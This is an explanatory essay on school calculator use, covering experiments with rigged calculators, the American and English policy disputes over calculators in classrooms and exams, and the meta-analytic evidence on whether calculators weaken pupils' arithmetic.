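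Neither teachers' ratings of the students' ability nor the students' comfort with the calculator predicted which answer they chose. Five students said they would trust the calculator because they doubted their own mathematics, and their teachers rated three of these among the strongest in the class. In the experiments with rigged calculators, however, more numerate students were more suspicious. Knowledge may help people notice a conflict more than it helps them decide whether they or the calculator made the mistake. But everyone in the survey was good enough to take advanced calculus, which made an effect of ability harder to detect, and what students say they would do may differ from what they do in an exam.

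Teaching may affect the choice more. McCulloch and colleagues describe a case study by Doerr and Zangor in which a teacher stressed that students should use their own reasoning to check and question the calculator's results. The students did not accept those results blindly.

### Is it reasonable to believe the calculator?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the participants behaved sensibly. Real calculators almost never get a sum wrong, while people often do, so when the display and a rough estimate disagree, it is reasonable to doubt the estimate. On this view, the researchers tricked participants with a situation that hardly ever occurs outside a laboratory.

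But a perfect calculator will show a wrong answer if the user presses the wrong keys. A student who types 1934 instead of 1942 will see 60, as the students with the rigged calculator did. Larger errors are just as easy to make. To average 70, 80 and 90, someone might type 70 + 80 + 90 ÷ 3 into a scientific calculator, which does the division first and shows 180. The right answer is 80, so this result is 125% too high, a slightly larger error than those in the second and third studies.

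Wu (2003), in *Calculator Literacy*, repeats a story about Tamika, a ten-year-old who wanted to know the total price of a 60-cent bag of potato chips and a $1.15 cookie. She left out a decimal point and announced that the total was $61.15. Wu also tested students' calculator skills and found that the most common mistake on questions that did not require graphing was misplacing brackets. In Hachette Learning's *arithmetic without a calculator*, a teacher reports sometimes getting six or seven different answers to the same question from one class, all because students had pressed the wrong buttons or forgotten the order of operations.

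So a student who sees a strange answer should ask whether she is more likely to have mistyped the sum or misjudged the estimate, and this depends on how far apart the two are. Suppose she mistypes 2% of her sums, and her estimates are off by more than 20% one time in ten. If every typing mistake produces a gap of more than 20%, the chance that such a gap comes from a typing mistake is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

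and she is right to suspect her estimate first. Now suppose that her estimates are off by a factor of more than two only once in a thousand sums, and that half of her typing mistakes produce a gap that large. When she sees one, the chance that she mistyped is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

and she should believe her estimate. The objection therefore works quite well for small errors, which even a good estimator could reasonably put down to rounding. It does not excuse accepting 114 as the difference between 1942 and 1994. And even a 17% chance of a typing mistake may be reason enough to type the sum again, which takes a few seconds.

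Retyping a calculation could not correct a rigged calculator, but in ordinary life it would usually correct a typing mistake. Many of the students who re-checked would therefore have corrected the error if it had been their own. More worryingly, most students never retyped anything.

Retyping does not help a student who has chosen the wrong procedure. In the second and third studies, LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25² with a calculator that worked normally. By convention the square applies only to the 5.25, so the answer is −27.5625, but only 7 of 120 students got it right in the second study and 9 of 122 in the third. In the second study, 74 students typed 5.25 × 5.25, and 69 of them then gave a positive answer, thinking that two minus signs would cancel. Another 22 typed −5.25 × −5.25, and all of them got it wrong. Students with this misconception would get the same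 wrong answer whether they retyped the problem or worked it out by hand, so the calculus students who planned to trust an answer once both methods agreed would have been misled too.

A better version of the objection is that the experiments could underestimate how often people catch their own mistakes. The students with rigged calculators had typed the problem correctly, and may have known it. Someone who presses the wrong key might feel her finger slip or see the wrong number on the screen.

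This is possible, but people seem to be poor judges of whether they have entered something correctly. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), people who had just built a spreadsheet estimated how likely it was to contain an error. Those who had worked alone put the chance at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. People working in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made one. A spreadsheet gives far more opportunities for mistakes than a single sum, so these error rates do not apply to calculators, though the overconfidence may. The first study by LaCour and colleagues provides limited but more direct evidence. Of the 120 students whose calculator worked properly, 16 got the division wrong, and none of them typed it in again.

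A calculator can also mislead someone who has pressed all the right keys. *Bridging knowing and proving in mathematics* (2014) describes a study by Guin and Trouche, who asked upper secondary students for the limit of ln(x) + 10 sin(x) as x grows without bound. The sine term stays between −10 and 10 while the logarithm keeps growing, so the expression goes to infinity. But the logarithm grows slowly, reaching 10 only when x is about 22,000, and in an ordinary graphing window the curve seems to do little more than go up and down. Of the students with a graphing calculator, 25% answered wrongly, compared with 5% of those without one.

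## What did each side of the calculator dispute predict, and how was policy made?

Teachers and parents had been arguing about calculators for years when Robert Reys and his colleagues tested good estimators with a rigged calculator in 1980. They worried mainly about whether children who used calculators would still learn arithmetic.

### Cheap calculators reach the classroom

The argument began when calculators became cheap. The historian Bronwen Everill (2025) recounts in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* that pocket models cost hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s, but some sold for as little as $8 by 1976. Time magazine put 1974 sales at about 12 million. Schools could no longer control whether children had calculators, so they had to decide how to respond. An administrator in Princeton warned in 1976 against ignoring the question when "the kid has them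 anyway".

Pupils had used slide rules and tables of logarithms for generations with little controversy. *Calculating Machines in Schools* (1977), by the Scottish Central Committee on Mathematics, explains why. To multiply 7 by 9 with logarithms, a pupil has to look up two numbers, add 0.845 and 0.954, look up the result, and then decide whether the answer is 6.3, 63 or 630. A slide rule user also has to place the decimal point. These aids were useless to anyone without some feel for numbers, and schools gave them only to older pupils, whereas a child in primary school can get 63 from a calculator by pressing four keys.

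Many people had both hopes and fears about calculators. In October 1974, the journal *The Mathematics Teacher* published a survey of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople, later reprinted in MCATA's *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), a collection from Alberta's mathematics teachers. Of those who replied, 96% expected calculators to allow more realistic problems and so motivate pupils, but 72% opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator, and 84% thought many workers and consumers still needed to calculate quickly and accurately.

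That December, Rockwell International sponsored a symposium for teachers in Chicago, where the audience tried out the company's calculators. The symposium's chairman, Max Bell of the University of Chicago, thought the hardest objection to overcome, after cost, would be people's feeling that it was morally wrong for arithmetic to suddenly become easy after always being so hard. When asked what to tell a worried school board, Bell said he hoped pupils would not lose the ability to do ordinary calculations, but suspected that it would take more research to show this.

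### The predictions

Pendleton reported in the 1975 article *Calculators in the Classroom* that opponents predicted children would be helpless when the batteries ran out. Some respondents to the 1974 survey expected pupils to become dependent on calculators or mentally lazy. Frank Hawthorne of the New York State Education Department told Pendleton that a calculator was valuable only to someone who understood the ideas behind its answers.

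Supporters expected calculators to save time. George Springer, who taught mathematics at Indiana University, said children could solve more interesting problems if long divisions no longer discouraged them. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of mathematics teachers, made the same prediction in *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979). The NCTM added that pupils would have to concentrate on analysing problems and choosing the right operation, and that their attitudes to mathematics could improve. Charles Nelson, a Chicago teacher, wanted calculators to make mathematics more accessible to weaker pupils. He would give one to a child who reached seventh or eighth grade without knowing the multiplication tables, so that the child could get on with the rest of the work.

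The table restates these predictions in a form that evidence could contradict.

| Side | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Pupils who use calculators will get worse at arithmetic | They do as well as other pupils on unaided tests |
| Critics | Pupils will come to depend on calculators | They manage simple sums when they have no calculator, and don't reach for one when they do |
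| Critics | Pupils will get answers without understanding them | They choose the right operation, and explain it, as well as other pupils |
| Supporters | Lessons will have more time for harder and more realistic problems | Lessons stay the same, or pupils get no better at such problems |
| Supporters | Attitudes to mathematics will improve | Any improvement fades with the novelty |
| Supporters | Weak pupils will reach mathematics that poor arithmetic had closed to them | They get no further than similar pupils without calculators |

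Both sides could be right, because they were mostly predicting different things. A class might get worse at long division and better at solving problems. Some predictions also depended on how schools used the calculator. Joseph Hohlfeld, writing from Iowa in the Alberta collection, expected pupils to learn less if they used calculators for exercises designed for pencil and paper, but thought they might learn more if schools rewrote the exercises. To test this, researchers would have to know how a class used its calculators as well as whether it had them.

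The Scottish committee expected calculators to erode arithmetic skills and did not mind losing some of them. Its members thought it would be unimportant if a generation grew up with only a general idea of how to divide 2,876.52 by 346.9 on paper, but "quite disastrous" if people could not answer 8 × 6 from memory.

### American recommendations and examination rules

Professional bodies in the United States supported calculator use in schools early on. Audrey Watters of Hack Education recounts that in 1975 a national advisory committee recommended calculators for all classwork and examinations from eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. NCTM's *An Agenda for Action* (1980) extended the recommendation to every grade, but held that young children must do much of their early number work without calculators. According to the preface, the board relied on surveys of classroom practice, national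 test results and a large survey of opinion.

Schools were slower to change. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) describes resistance that persisted after price and battery life were no longer good reasons for it. An international study of the early 1980s, which Foxman and Duffin discuss in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, found that calculators had a negligible influence on mathematics teaching in the 19 participating countries.

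NCTM pressed harder in its 1989 curriculum standards. According to Education Week (1989), it wanted schools to move away from paper-and-pencil drill and towards problem solving, with calculators and computers in all grades. The following month, a critic in Education Week (1989) accused reformers of confusing mathematics with the tools mathematicians use, and argued that students who skipped basic manipulations would never build confidence. The photographs in one reform report showed plenty of calculators but no student with just a pencil, paper and "a mess of calculations".

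In the "math wars" of the 1990s, the calculator dispute became part of a wider fight over teaching reform. Parents saw homework unlike anything they had done at school. According to Everill, "back to basics" became mainly a Republican cause and reform a Democratic one, and stories about parents having to teach their own children the multiplication tables drowned out explanations that schools still taught the basics.

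Meanwhile, examination boards had to decide whether to allow calculators. Watters writes that the College Board, which runs national examinations for university applicants, allowed them in its Advanced Placement calculus examination in 1983. It banned them a year later as unfair to students who did not own one, then made them compulsory about a decade after that. In 1986 Connecticut became the first state to require calculators in a state test, so that pupils could solve more complex problems. New York allowed them in 1991 and required them a year later, but California banned them from its statewide tests in 1997.

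The best-known change came in 1994, when the College Board let students use calculators on the SAT, the test that many American universities use for admission. In the first year 87% of students brought one, and by 1997 95% did. After that, teachers would have found it hard to keep calculators out of the classroom. Yet the College Board says that every question can be solved without one.

The SAT also gives some evidence on whether calculators widened access. Watters cites research published in 2002 that found white students used calculators more often than other groups, and students with graphing calculators scored higher than those with simpler ones. Students with the most basic kind scored only about 20 points higher than those who used none. These gaps show that letting everyone bring a calculator did not put all students in the same position, but they do not show how calculators affected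 scores, because better students may have bought better calculators.

NCTM later softened its tone. In Education Week (2000), critics of its 1989 standards commended it for admitting serious flaws in them when it published a new version. Its next statement on calculators emphasised a "balance" between calculators and pencil and paper, according to *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005).

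### England from Cockcroft to the ban

Foxman and Duffin report that by 1978 most English examination boards allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. The government's committee of inquiry into mathematics teaching (Cockcroft, 1982) received very mixed opinions on calculators. One correspondent wanted children to use their "loaf and not a calculator", while another thought calculators would let barely numerate students overcome their weaknesses. The committee noticed that many correspondents greatly overestimated how common calculators were in schools. In very many primary classrooms, nobody used them.

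The public feared that children who used calculators too early would never become fluent in calculation or remember basic number facts. Cockcroft's committee took this seriously but cited American research in which the weight of evidence was that calculators had not harmed basic computation. The committee wanted children to know their number facts up to 10 × 10, but it saw no benefit in practising long division on paper. It also recommended that examination boards assume by 1985 that every candidate would have access to a calculator.

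The committee answered the objection about fairness by comparing costs. A large secondary school could buy 200 calculators, enough for a whole year group, for at most £2,000. Equipping its rooms for science, crafts and cookery cost about £150,000, while equipping its mathematics rooms cost about £10,000. The calculators would cost at most about one seventieth of the difference between those two amounts.

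The government welcomed the report, and by 1985 it had distributed 100,000 copies of a guide to the report for primary schools, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1985). *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?* (Boorman, 2015) describes how a working group set up in 1987 to plan a national curriculum recommended leaving out targets for written multiplication and division. But the education secretary gave written methods more emphasis than the group had wanted, and warned teachers about the risks of calculators.

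Critics began to cite international comparisons. In a 1990s pamphlet for the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, John Marks called for a ban on calculators in national tests. According to Tes' *Calculators under fire again*, Marks pointed out that only 20% of British 13-year-olds could work out half of four fifths, compared with 72% of Germans. Foxman and Duffin later examined a 1991 comparison of 20 countries and concluded that there was little or no correlation between calculator use and scores. Korea and Switzerland did well and kept calculators out until late in secondary school, while England and the United States were liberal with calculators and had low scores in number. But France and the former Soviet Union also did well, without bans. England's number scores had also been low in 1981, before calculators were common in its schools.

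Ministers cited international rankings again in 2011. In the Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* (2011), the schools minister Nick Gibb said that calculators had made too many children dependent and weakened their mental and written arithmetic. He was stating the critics' first two predictions as facts. The department noted that the UK had fallen from 8th to 28th in mathematics in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It added that in 2007 only 2% of ten-year-olds in England were not allowed to use calculators, against an international average of 54%. Gibb also cited a report by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, on 20 successful primary schools, most of which introduced calculators late, but this is weak evidence unless less successful schools introduced them earlier.

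Pupils who are allowed calculators may also do much of their work without them. Tes' *Minister's critics multiply as he says* used the same 2007 survey to show that 81% of pupils in England spent more than half their lesson time practising basic calculations without a calculator. The figure was 73% in Singapore, where 98% of teachers banned calculators, and 50% in Hong Kong. David Reynolds, who had chaired the task force behind England's numeracy strategy, said that one could find 50 differences between schools in England and Shanghai, and that calculator use was not one of the more powerful ones. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* reported that the head of the UK Statistics Authority had raised concerns about the government's claim of a slump in the rankings.

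The government went ahead anyway, and in November 2012 the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced that 11-year-olds would take their national mathematics tests without calculators from 2014. Until then, pupils had sat three papers, only one of which allowed calculators. In *2012 Comments on Using Calculators in Exams*, Truss (2012) predicted that the change would reduce dependency on calculators in the classroom. Under the new national curriculum, teachers were to introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only if pupils' written and mental arithmetic was secure.

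Haylock (2012), in *Calculator ban KS2 Maths Test*, replied that the other two papers already tested mental and written calculation, and that the calculator paper allowed a broader range of problems. Both countries used exam rules to try to change classroom practice. American boards had brought calculators into classrooms by allowing them in examinations, while English ministers hoped to get them out by removing them from a test.

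### A test with and without calculators

An English trial soon cast doubt on the claim that pupils depended on calculators. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which publishes a mathematics test for pupils aged nine and ten, had to turn its calculator paper into a non-calculator version. It tried the new version on a large representative sample of pupils. Stacey (2014), in *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up*, compared their results with those of pupils of equivalent ability who had taken the test with calculators two years earlier.

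The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average. They did significantly worse on only 2 of the 30 questions, and even those differences may mean little, since chance alone would produce about one at the usual significance threshold. Stacey concluded that the view that primary pupils depend too much on calculators "seems largely unfounded".

If most pupils had been unable to do such sums without a calculator, the average would have dropped, so the result is strong evidence against that kind of dependence. It is weaker evidence that calculators made no difference, because the two groups were different children, tested two years apart. Truss announced the ban between the two tests, so teachers may have given the later group more practice on paper. Pupils with calculators may also have pressed the wrong keys.

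A calculator may not have helped much with some of the questions. Truss had complained in Parliament about the national calculator paper, which in 2010 asked how many roses at 40p each you could buy for exactly £2. English primary schools also used calculators so little that a trial with their pupils may not reveal much about the effects of heavy use.

The trial also did not measure how habitually children used calculators. A child who can work out 5 × 40 may still reach for a calculator whenever there is one on the desk, which was part of Gibb's complaint. Nor did the trial test whether children accept whatever a calculator shows, because the calculators used in the earlier test worked and the pupils in the later test had none.

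### Did anyone ask whether pupils would notice a wrong answer?

People on both sides raised the question early, and they agreed that the remedy was estimation. Jill Horlick, a specialist in elementary mathematics, told Pendleton in 1975 that lessons with calculators put more emphasis on estimating and on judging which answers are reasonable. At the Chicago symposium, George Immerzeel, who had taught with calculators for ten years, said that children still needed quick recall of basic arithmetic because they could not estimate without it. The more cautious Scottish committee warned that mistakes with calculators tend to be large. It said that a numerate person knows before pressing a key that 19.35 × 21.77 will be close to 400.

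Estimation soon became part of official advice. NCSM, an organization of mathematics supervisors for American school districts, included it among ten basic skills in its *Position Paper on Basic Mathematical Skills* (1977). Another was "alertness to the reasonableness of results", which NCSM called essential because of the spread of calculating devices. An update, *Essential Mathematics for the 21st Century* (1989), called for number sense, a feel for the size of numbers and the effect of operations, so that students could judge the results of calculations.

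Cockcroft's committee recommended more specific habits. Pupils should repeat a calculation, if possible with the numbers in a different order, check subtraction by addition and division by multiplication, and estimate the answer. A student who followed this advice with the rigged calculator in Louisiana would have checked the subtraction by adding 60 to 1942 on paper, got 2002 instead of 1994, and known something was wrong.

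There were already signs that pupils would not do this. The Scottish committee called their unwillingness to make even rudimentary checks "a constant source of disappointment". Bell had found that children tended to accept whatever the calculator showed, though they accepted their own written answers just as readily. One Chicago teacher described how pupils aged seven to ten first typed in sums they knew, such as 2 + 2. The calculator got these right, so they began to trust it, and soon felt it could give them the answers they wanted.

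But the evidence that shaped policy did not show how often pupils notice a wrong answer. The American studies in Cockcroft's summary had looked at computation, attitudes, understanding of concepts and problem solving. Ministers in 2011 cited rankings, classroom rules and the practice of successful schools. The experiment by Reys and his colleagues would have been a problem for everyone who relied on estimation as a safeguard, since their good estimators usually gave up their own estimates and believed the calculator.

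Schools may have encouraged children to defer to calculators. In 1979, NCTM listed using the calculator as an "answer key" to check pupils' work, and Cockcroft's committee also saw advantages in this. The Scottish committee suggested a game in which children compared their estimates and used the calculator to judge them. These uses are sensible, but a child who has spent years checking her sums against a calculator has had little practice in doubting it.

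Schools were also slow to start teaching estimation. Foxman and Duffin observed in the 1990s that some countries had added it to their curricula only later, and that advice to teach mental calculation had little effect in England until shortly before they wrote.

Even an expert's estimate can be too rough to catch some errors. In *Speaking Out for Calculators*, Pagni (1992) argued that students should use a calculator for 7,839 × 6,859 but know that the answer should be about 6,000 × 7,000, or 42 million. The exact answer is 53,767,701, which is 28% higher. A faulty calculator that gave answers 20% too low would have shown about 43 million, much closer to the estimate than the correct answer is. Rounding to 8,000 × 7,000 gives 56 million, which is close enough to the correct answer to expose the fault.

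In a November 2011 debate recorded in Hansard's *Calculators in Schools* (2011), Truss, then a backbencher, asked Gibb, a minister, whether understanding basic operations lets people check that their calculator is right, for instance when they consider a mortgage. Gibb agreed, and said that knowing the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 gives people an instinct for numbers that lets them spot at once when a nurse's dose is wrong by a factor of five, ten or twenty.

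LaCour and colleagues found that more numerate students were more suspicious of a rigged calculator, which supports Gibb's view that skill with numbers helps people notice errors. The finding doesn't show whether banning calculators in tests gives pupils that skill. Gibb probably overestimated how obvious such errors are. When the rigged calculator showed 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, nearly eight times the correct answer, only about a third of the students who saw it became suspicious.

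## Did calculators in class weaken arithmetic?

The critics' first prediction, that pupils who used calculators would get worse at arithmetic, was the easiest to test. A researcher could let one class use calculators, keep them out of another, and then give both a pencil-and-paper test. By 2002 researchers had run well over a hundred studies roughly like this.

### A typical trial

*Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* describes a fairly typical study of 175 pupils in six sixth-grade classes at two schools. In each school, two classes used calculators and one used only pencil and paper. All six classes studied the same material on decimals and metric units for 30 to 50 minutes a day for 25 days. Pupils took tests before the lessons, straight after them and again later.

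The researcher chose at random which classes would have calculators, but the classes already existed, so nobody could shuffle the pupils. This makes the trial smaller than it looks, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. If n pupils sit in classes of m, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between classes, they provide only as much information as

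n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent pupils. With 29 pupils in a class and ρ = 0.15, the 175 pupils are worth about 34.

A trial of that size will detect only a large effect, so reviewers combine many trials in a meta-analysis. Ellington (2000) combined 53 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*. She converted each result to an effect size, where positive numbers favour calculators, and averaged the effect sizes, giving larger studies more weight. With n₁ and n₂ pupils in the two groups, a study's weight is roughly n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). Suppose one study has 50 pupils in each group and an effect of 0.3, and another has 200 in each group and an effect of zero. Their weights are 25 and 100, so the pooled effect is 0.3 × 25/125 = 0.06.

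These weights are mostly based on the number of pupils, not classes, so the pooled figures look more precise than they are. Ellington also did not exclude any studies for flawed design. But 34 of her 53 studies were doctoral dissertations and only eight were journal articles. Students usually have to submit a dissertation whatever it finds, while journals tend to prefer striking results, so her collection probably leaves out fewer studies with unimpressive results than most do.

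### Results with and without the calculator

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published the first large meta-analysis of calculator trials in 1986. Ellington published another in 2003, which updated her dissertation. She applied Hembree's method to later studies, and Dessart supervised both her and Hembree. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) sets the main results side by side. The table gives effect sizes, with the number of studies for each in brackets.

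| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 (79 studies) | Ellington, 2003 (54 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation skill, unaided test | 0.137 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation skill, aided test | 0.636 (29) | 0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | 0.203 (33) | 0.22 (12) |
| Attitudes to mathematics | 0.19 (56) | 0.20 (12) |

If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.137 puts the average pupil in a calculator class at about the 55th percentile of the comparison classes, and an effect of −0.02 puts her at the 49th. Few teachers would notice either difference. These trials suggest that pupils who had used calculators in class could do arithmetic without them about as well as pupils who had not.

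The aided effect of 0.636 would put the average calculator pupil at the 74th percentile, but it is weak evidence of learning because only the calculator group had calculators in those tests. A pupil who had learned nothing from the lessons could still score higher by using the calculator to do the sums.

Some figures in the same column measure different things. Ellington's −0.02 is for computation without a calculator, while her 0.32 is for a broader category, including understanding of concepts, with one. The effect on computation with a calculator was 0.41, and the effect on the broader category without one was 0.17. So calculators raised computation scores when pupils could use them and had almost no effect on those scores when they couldn't. Hembree and Dessart's figure for problem solving comes from tests taken without calculators and leaves out Grades 4 and 7.

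The averages are small, but the individual results vary widely. Ellington's dissertation had 37 results for unaided computation, ranging from −1.33 to 1.61. When she grouped them by ability, weak pupils seemed to gain from calculators (0.30), mixed classes barely changed (0.08), and able pupils seemed to lose (−0.31, though the results in this group varied too much for her to rely on the average). This pattern fits the view of Charles Nelson, the Chicago teacher who wanted calculators for pupils who had never learned their tables. But Ellington had excluded one extreme result for weak pupils (−1.09) and one for able pupils (0.87), and each exclusion widened the gap between the two groups. Hembree and Dessart had found that weak pupils did slightly worse with calculators (−0.107), a difference that chance could explain. Together, the two meta-analyses don't settle whether weak pupils gain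 or lose.

Supporters can point to the last two rows of the table, where pupils who had used calculators were a little better at solving problems and liked mathematics a little more. The gain in attitudes is less certain, because Ellington's dissertation had found a significant effect only for graphing calculators, not for calculators in general. A trial of a few weeks also can't show whether better attitudes last after the novelty wears off.

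### The exception in Grade 4

Hembree and Dessart found one grade in which calculators appeared to do harm. In seven studies of Grade 4, where pupils are nine or ten, the calculator classes scored 0.152 standard deviations lower on unaided calculation. That is enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind the 1986 article, concluded that sustained calculator use in Grade 4 "appears to damage" basic skills, although calculators improved the average student's skills in other grades.

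The obvious explanation is timing. American schools in those years usually introduced multiplication facts in second and third grade and expected pupils to master the whole table in fourth. Typing 7 × 8 into a calculator takes away a chance to practise remembering 56, which matters little once a child already knows the answer.

A later experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz on calculators in elementary schools, reported in *Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008), fits this explanation. Calculators made no difference to the performance of pupils who had a solid understanding of multiplication, but lowered the performance of those who struggled with it. If this is right, the effect depends on whether a child has learned the arithmetic facts yet, and Grade 4 matters only because many American children were still learning them then.

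But the explanation predicts more harm than Hembree found. Third-graders were also learning multiplication facts, and many fifth-graders must still have been weak at written division, yet only Grade 4 showed a loss. Weak pupils in every grade should also have suffered, but the two meta-analyses found opposite effects for them.

Chance could also produce a single bad grade. Suppose calculators had no effect at any age and a reviewer tested ten grades separately at the usual 5% level. The probability of at least one significantly negative result would be

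1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

It would be somewhat lower if the true effect were slightly positive, as the other grades suggest. The significance of the Grade 4 result also depends on treating pupils as independent. If classes differed as much as in the example of the 175 pupils, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √5.2, or about 2.3, and a result that just reached the 5% level would have a p-value of about 0.39. The same correction would make the favourable averages less certain, though most rest on many more than seven studies.

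Later studies did not clearly repeat the finding. Ellington pooled results from mixed-ability classes from kindergarten to Grade 5 and found an effect of 0.07 on tests taken without calculators, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.16. She also describes Brian Smith's 1997 meta-analysis of 24 studies, which found no significant effect on achievement in Grades 4 to 6. Neither result separates out calculation in Grade 4, so the averages could hide a small loss there.

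Teachers may also have learned to use calculators better. In most of the studies Hembree pooled, pupils used calculators for computing, drill and checking written work, whereas in two thirds of Ellington's, calculators helped teach mathematical ideas. Hodgen and colleagues think this difference matters a great deal, and cite England's Calculator-Aware Number project, in which pupils learned mental methods alongside the calculator.

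Seven studies of this kind cannot establish that calculators harm nine-year-olds. But they give some reason for caution, because the proposed mechanism is plausible and a school loses little by withholding calculators until pupils know their times tables.

### Comparing countries and classrooms

Hodgen and colleagues summarise Jeremy Hodgen's analysis of TIMSS 2007, an international survey of mathematics and science. In England's Year 5 (equivalent to Grade 4), pupils in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use scored significantly lower than pupils in countries that restricted or banned it. In Year 9, when pupils are 13 or 14, those in countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those in countries with a ban.

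The reversal would make sense if calculators harmed children still learning arithmetic and helped those who had moved on to algebra. But countries that restrict calculators differ from the rest in many other ways. Singapore, where almost all primary teachers banned them, also has different textbooks, teacher training and private tuition. A handful of such countries could produce the Year 5 pattern even if calculators had no effect. In Year 9, the countries that allow free use may be richer, or may teach more advanced topics where calculators are useful.

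A better comparison would look at how scores changed in countries that changed their rules and in countries that did not. England offers a little evidence of this sort, since its number scores were already low before calculators became common.

The Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme followed English children between the ages of 5 and 11 for five years. Margaret Brown and her colleagues found that attainment was lower both where pupils rarely had access to calculators and where they had it on most days. This does not establish that moderate use is best, because teachers also adjust calculator use to suit their pupils. One teacher with a weak class may hand out calculators every day because the children cannot otherwise get through the work, while another may put them away to make time for practising number facts. Weak classes would then be found at both extremes of use even if calculators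 had no effect on attainment.

Following the same children over time helps to rule out some explanations, because researchers can account for how well the children did at the start. It doesn't reveal why a teacher chose to use calculators every day, and those reasons may also have affected the children's arithmetic. Ruling that out would require assigning the amount of calculator use at random.

Much of today's advice combines this evidence with the Grade 4 result. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils have more frequent access. This is reasonable, although the case for "not every day" rests on one exceptional grade and two correlations.

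### A stricter selection of trials

Reviews with stricter standards include far fewer studies. *Foundations for Success* (2008), the National Mathematics Advisory Panel's report to the American president, found only 11 studies of calculators that met its criteria, and all but one were at least 20 years old. These studies showed limited or no impact on calculation, problem solving or understanding of concepts over up to a year.

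This agrees fairly well with the meta-analyses on the question that worried parents most. Ellington excluded no studies for poor design and found an effect near zero when students worked without calculators. The panel excluded almost all the studies and also found little or no effect. If poor studies had masked serious damage to arithmetic, it should have shown up in the better ones. With only 11 studies, though, the panel could have missed a small effect in either direction.

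The panel still worried about fluency. It had surveyed the country's algebra teachers, who named calculator use in earlier grades as one of their concerns. It warned that if calculators impede automaticity, the quick and effortless recall of facts, fluency in computation will suffer. The panel did not claim to have shown that calculators do this. An untimed test might not detect such an effect, since a child who works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens can get the same mark as one who remembers it.

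The panel asked for high-quality research on both short-term and long-term effects, but ten years later Hodgen and colleagues based their conclusions on the same two meta-analyses, whose most recent studies date from 2002. They nevertheless rated the strength of the evidence as high. This does not really contradict the panel, because the trials give good evidence that using calculators in class for a few weeks or months does not weaken students' arithmetic, but almost none about the effect of several years' use.

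### Years of use

About 40% of the studies in Ellington's dissertation lasted 30 school days or less. In seven of them, pupils had no lessons with calculators and only used them in a test. A few trials were much longer, up to 650 school days, but most researchers tested pupils as soon as the lessons ended.

Only three of the 53 studies tested pupils again 2 to 12 weeks later. They produced four results for unaided calculation, with an average effect of −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.11). That interval includes both no loss and a loss more than twice as large as the one in Grade 4.

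Short trials would miss a harm that builds up slowly. Suppose calculators lowered pupils' arithmetic scores by 0.05 standard deviations a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this after one year, a researcher would need about 6,300 pupils in each group, even if each pupil's score were independent of the others. Over eight years, the same annual loss would add up to 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move the average pupil down to the 34th percentile. Nobody has shown that such a loss occurs, and short trials could just as easily miss a benefit of the same size.

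Almost none of the studies in Ellington's collection included the youngest children. One included kindergarten, one included first grade and none included second grade. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel singled out this gap, writing that researchers had not adequately investigated calculator use over several years from an early age.

Pupils in the comparison groups also had access to calculators. Ellington notes that virtually every American home had one within a few years of the price collapse. A pupil in a pencil-and-paper class could check her homework on it at home, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The trials therefore tested only the effect of using calculators in class.

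In nearly all these trials, pupils used calculators alongside ordinary arithmetic lessons rather than in place of them. Hembree's favourable conclusion is explicitly about calculators used together with traditional instruction. The studies did not test what happens when a school stops teaching written division because pupils have calculators. Its pupils would presumably get worse at written division.

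### Noticing wrong answers

None of these results shows whether pupils in calculator classes became better or worse at catching wrong answers. Between them, Hembree and Ellington looked for effects on calculation, concepts, problem solving, retention, transfer to other subjects, estimation and attitudes, but neither had a category for noticing errors.

Estimation is the skill closest to noticing a calculator's mistakes. Hembree found that calculator use had a positive but not statistically significant effect on estimation. Ellington tried to measure the same effect but couldn't, because none of her 53 studies reported data on it. Even a clear gain in estimation wouldn't have shown that students would reject a calculator's wrong answers, since the good estimators in the experiment by Reys and his colleagues usually believed a calculator rigged to give them.

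Rabe's 1981 review, which Ellington summarises, reports that teachers saw pupils with calculators stop to judge whether an answer was reasonable more often than pupils without them. The Scottish committee had complained of the opposite a few years earlier. Teachers' impressions are weak evidence here, because a pupil who only glances at the display looks much like one who has checked the answer.

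The Education Endowment Foundation still advises pupils to estimate an answer before they press any keys, which is advice both sides gave in the 1970s. Neither meta-analysis provides evidence on how often pupils taught this way notice a wrong answer.

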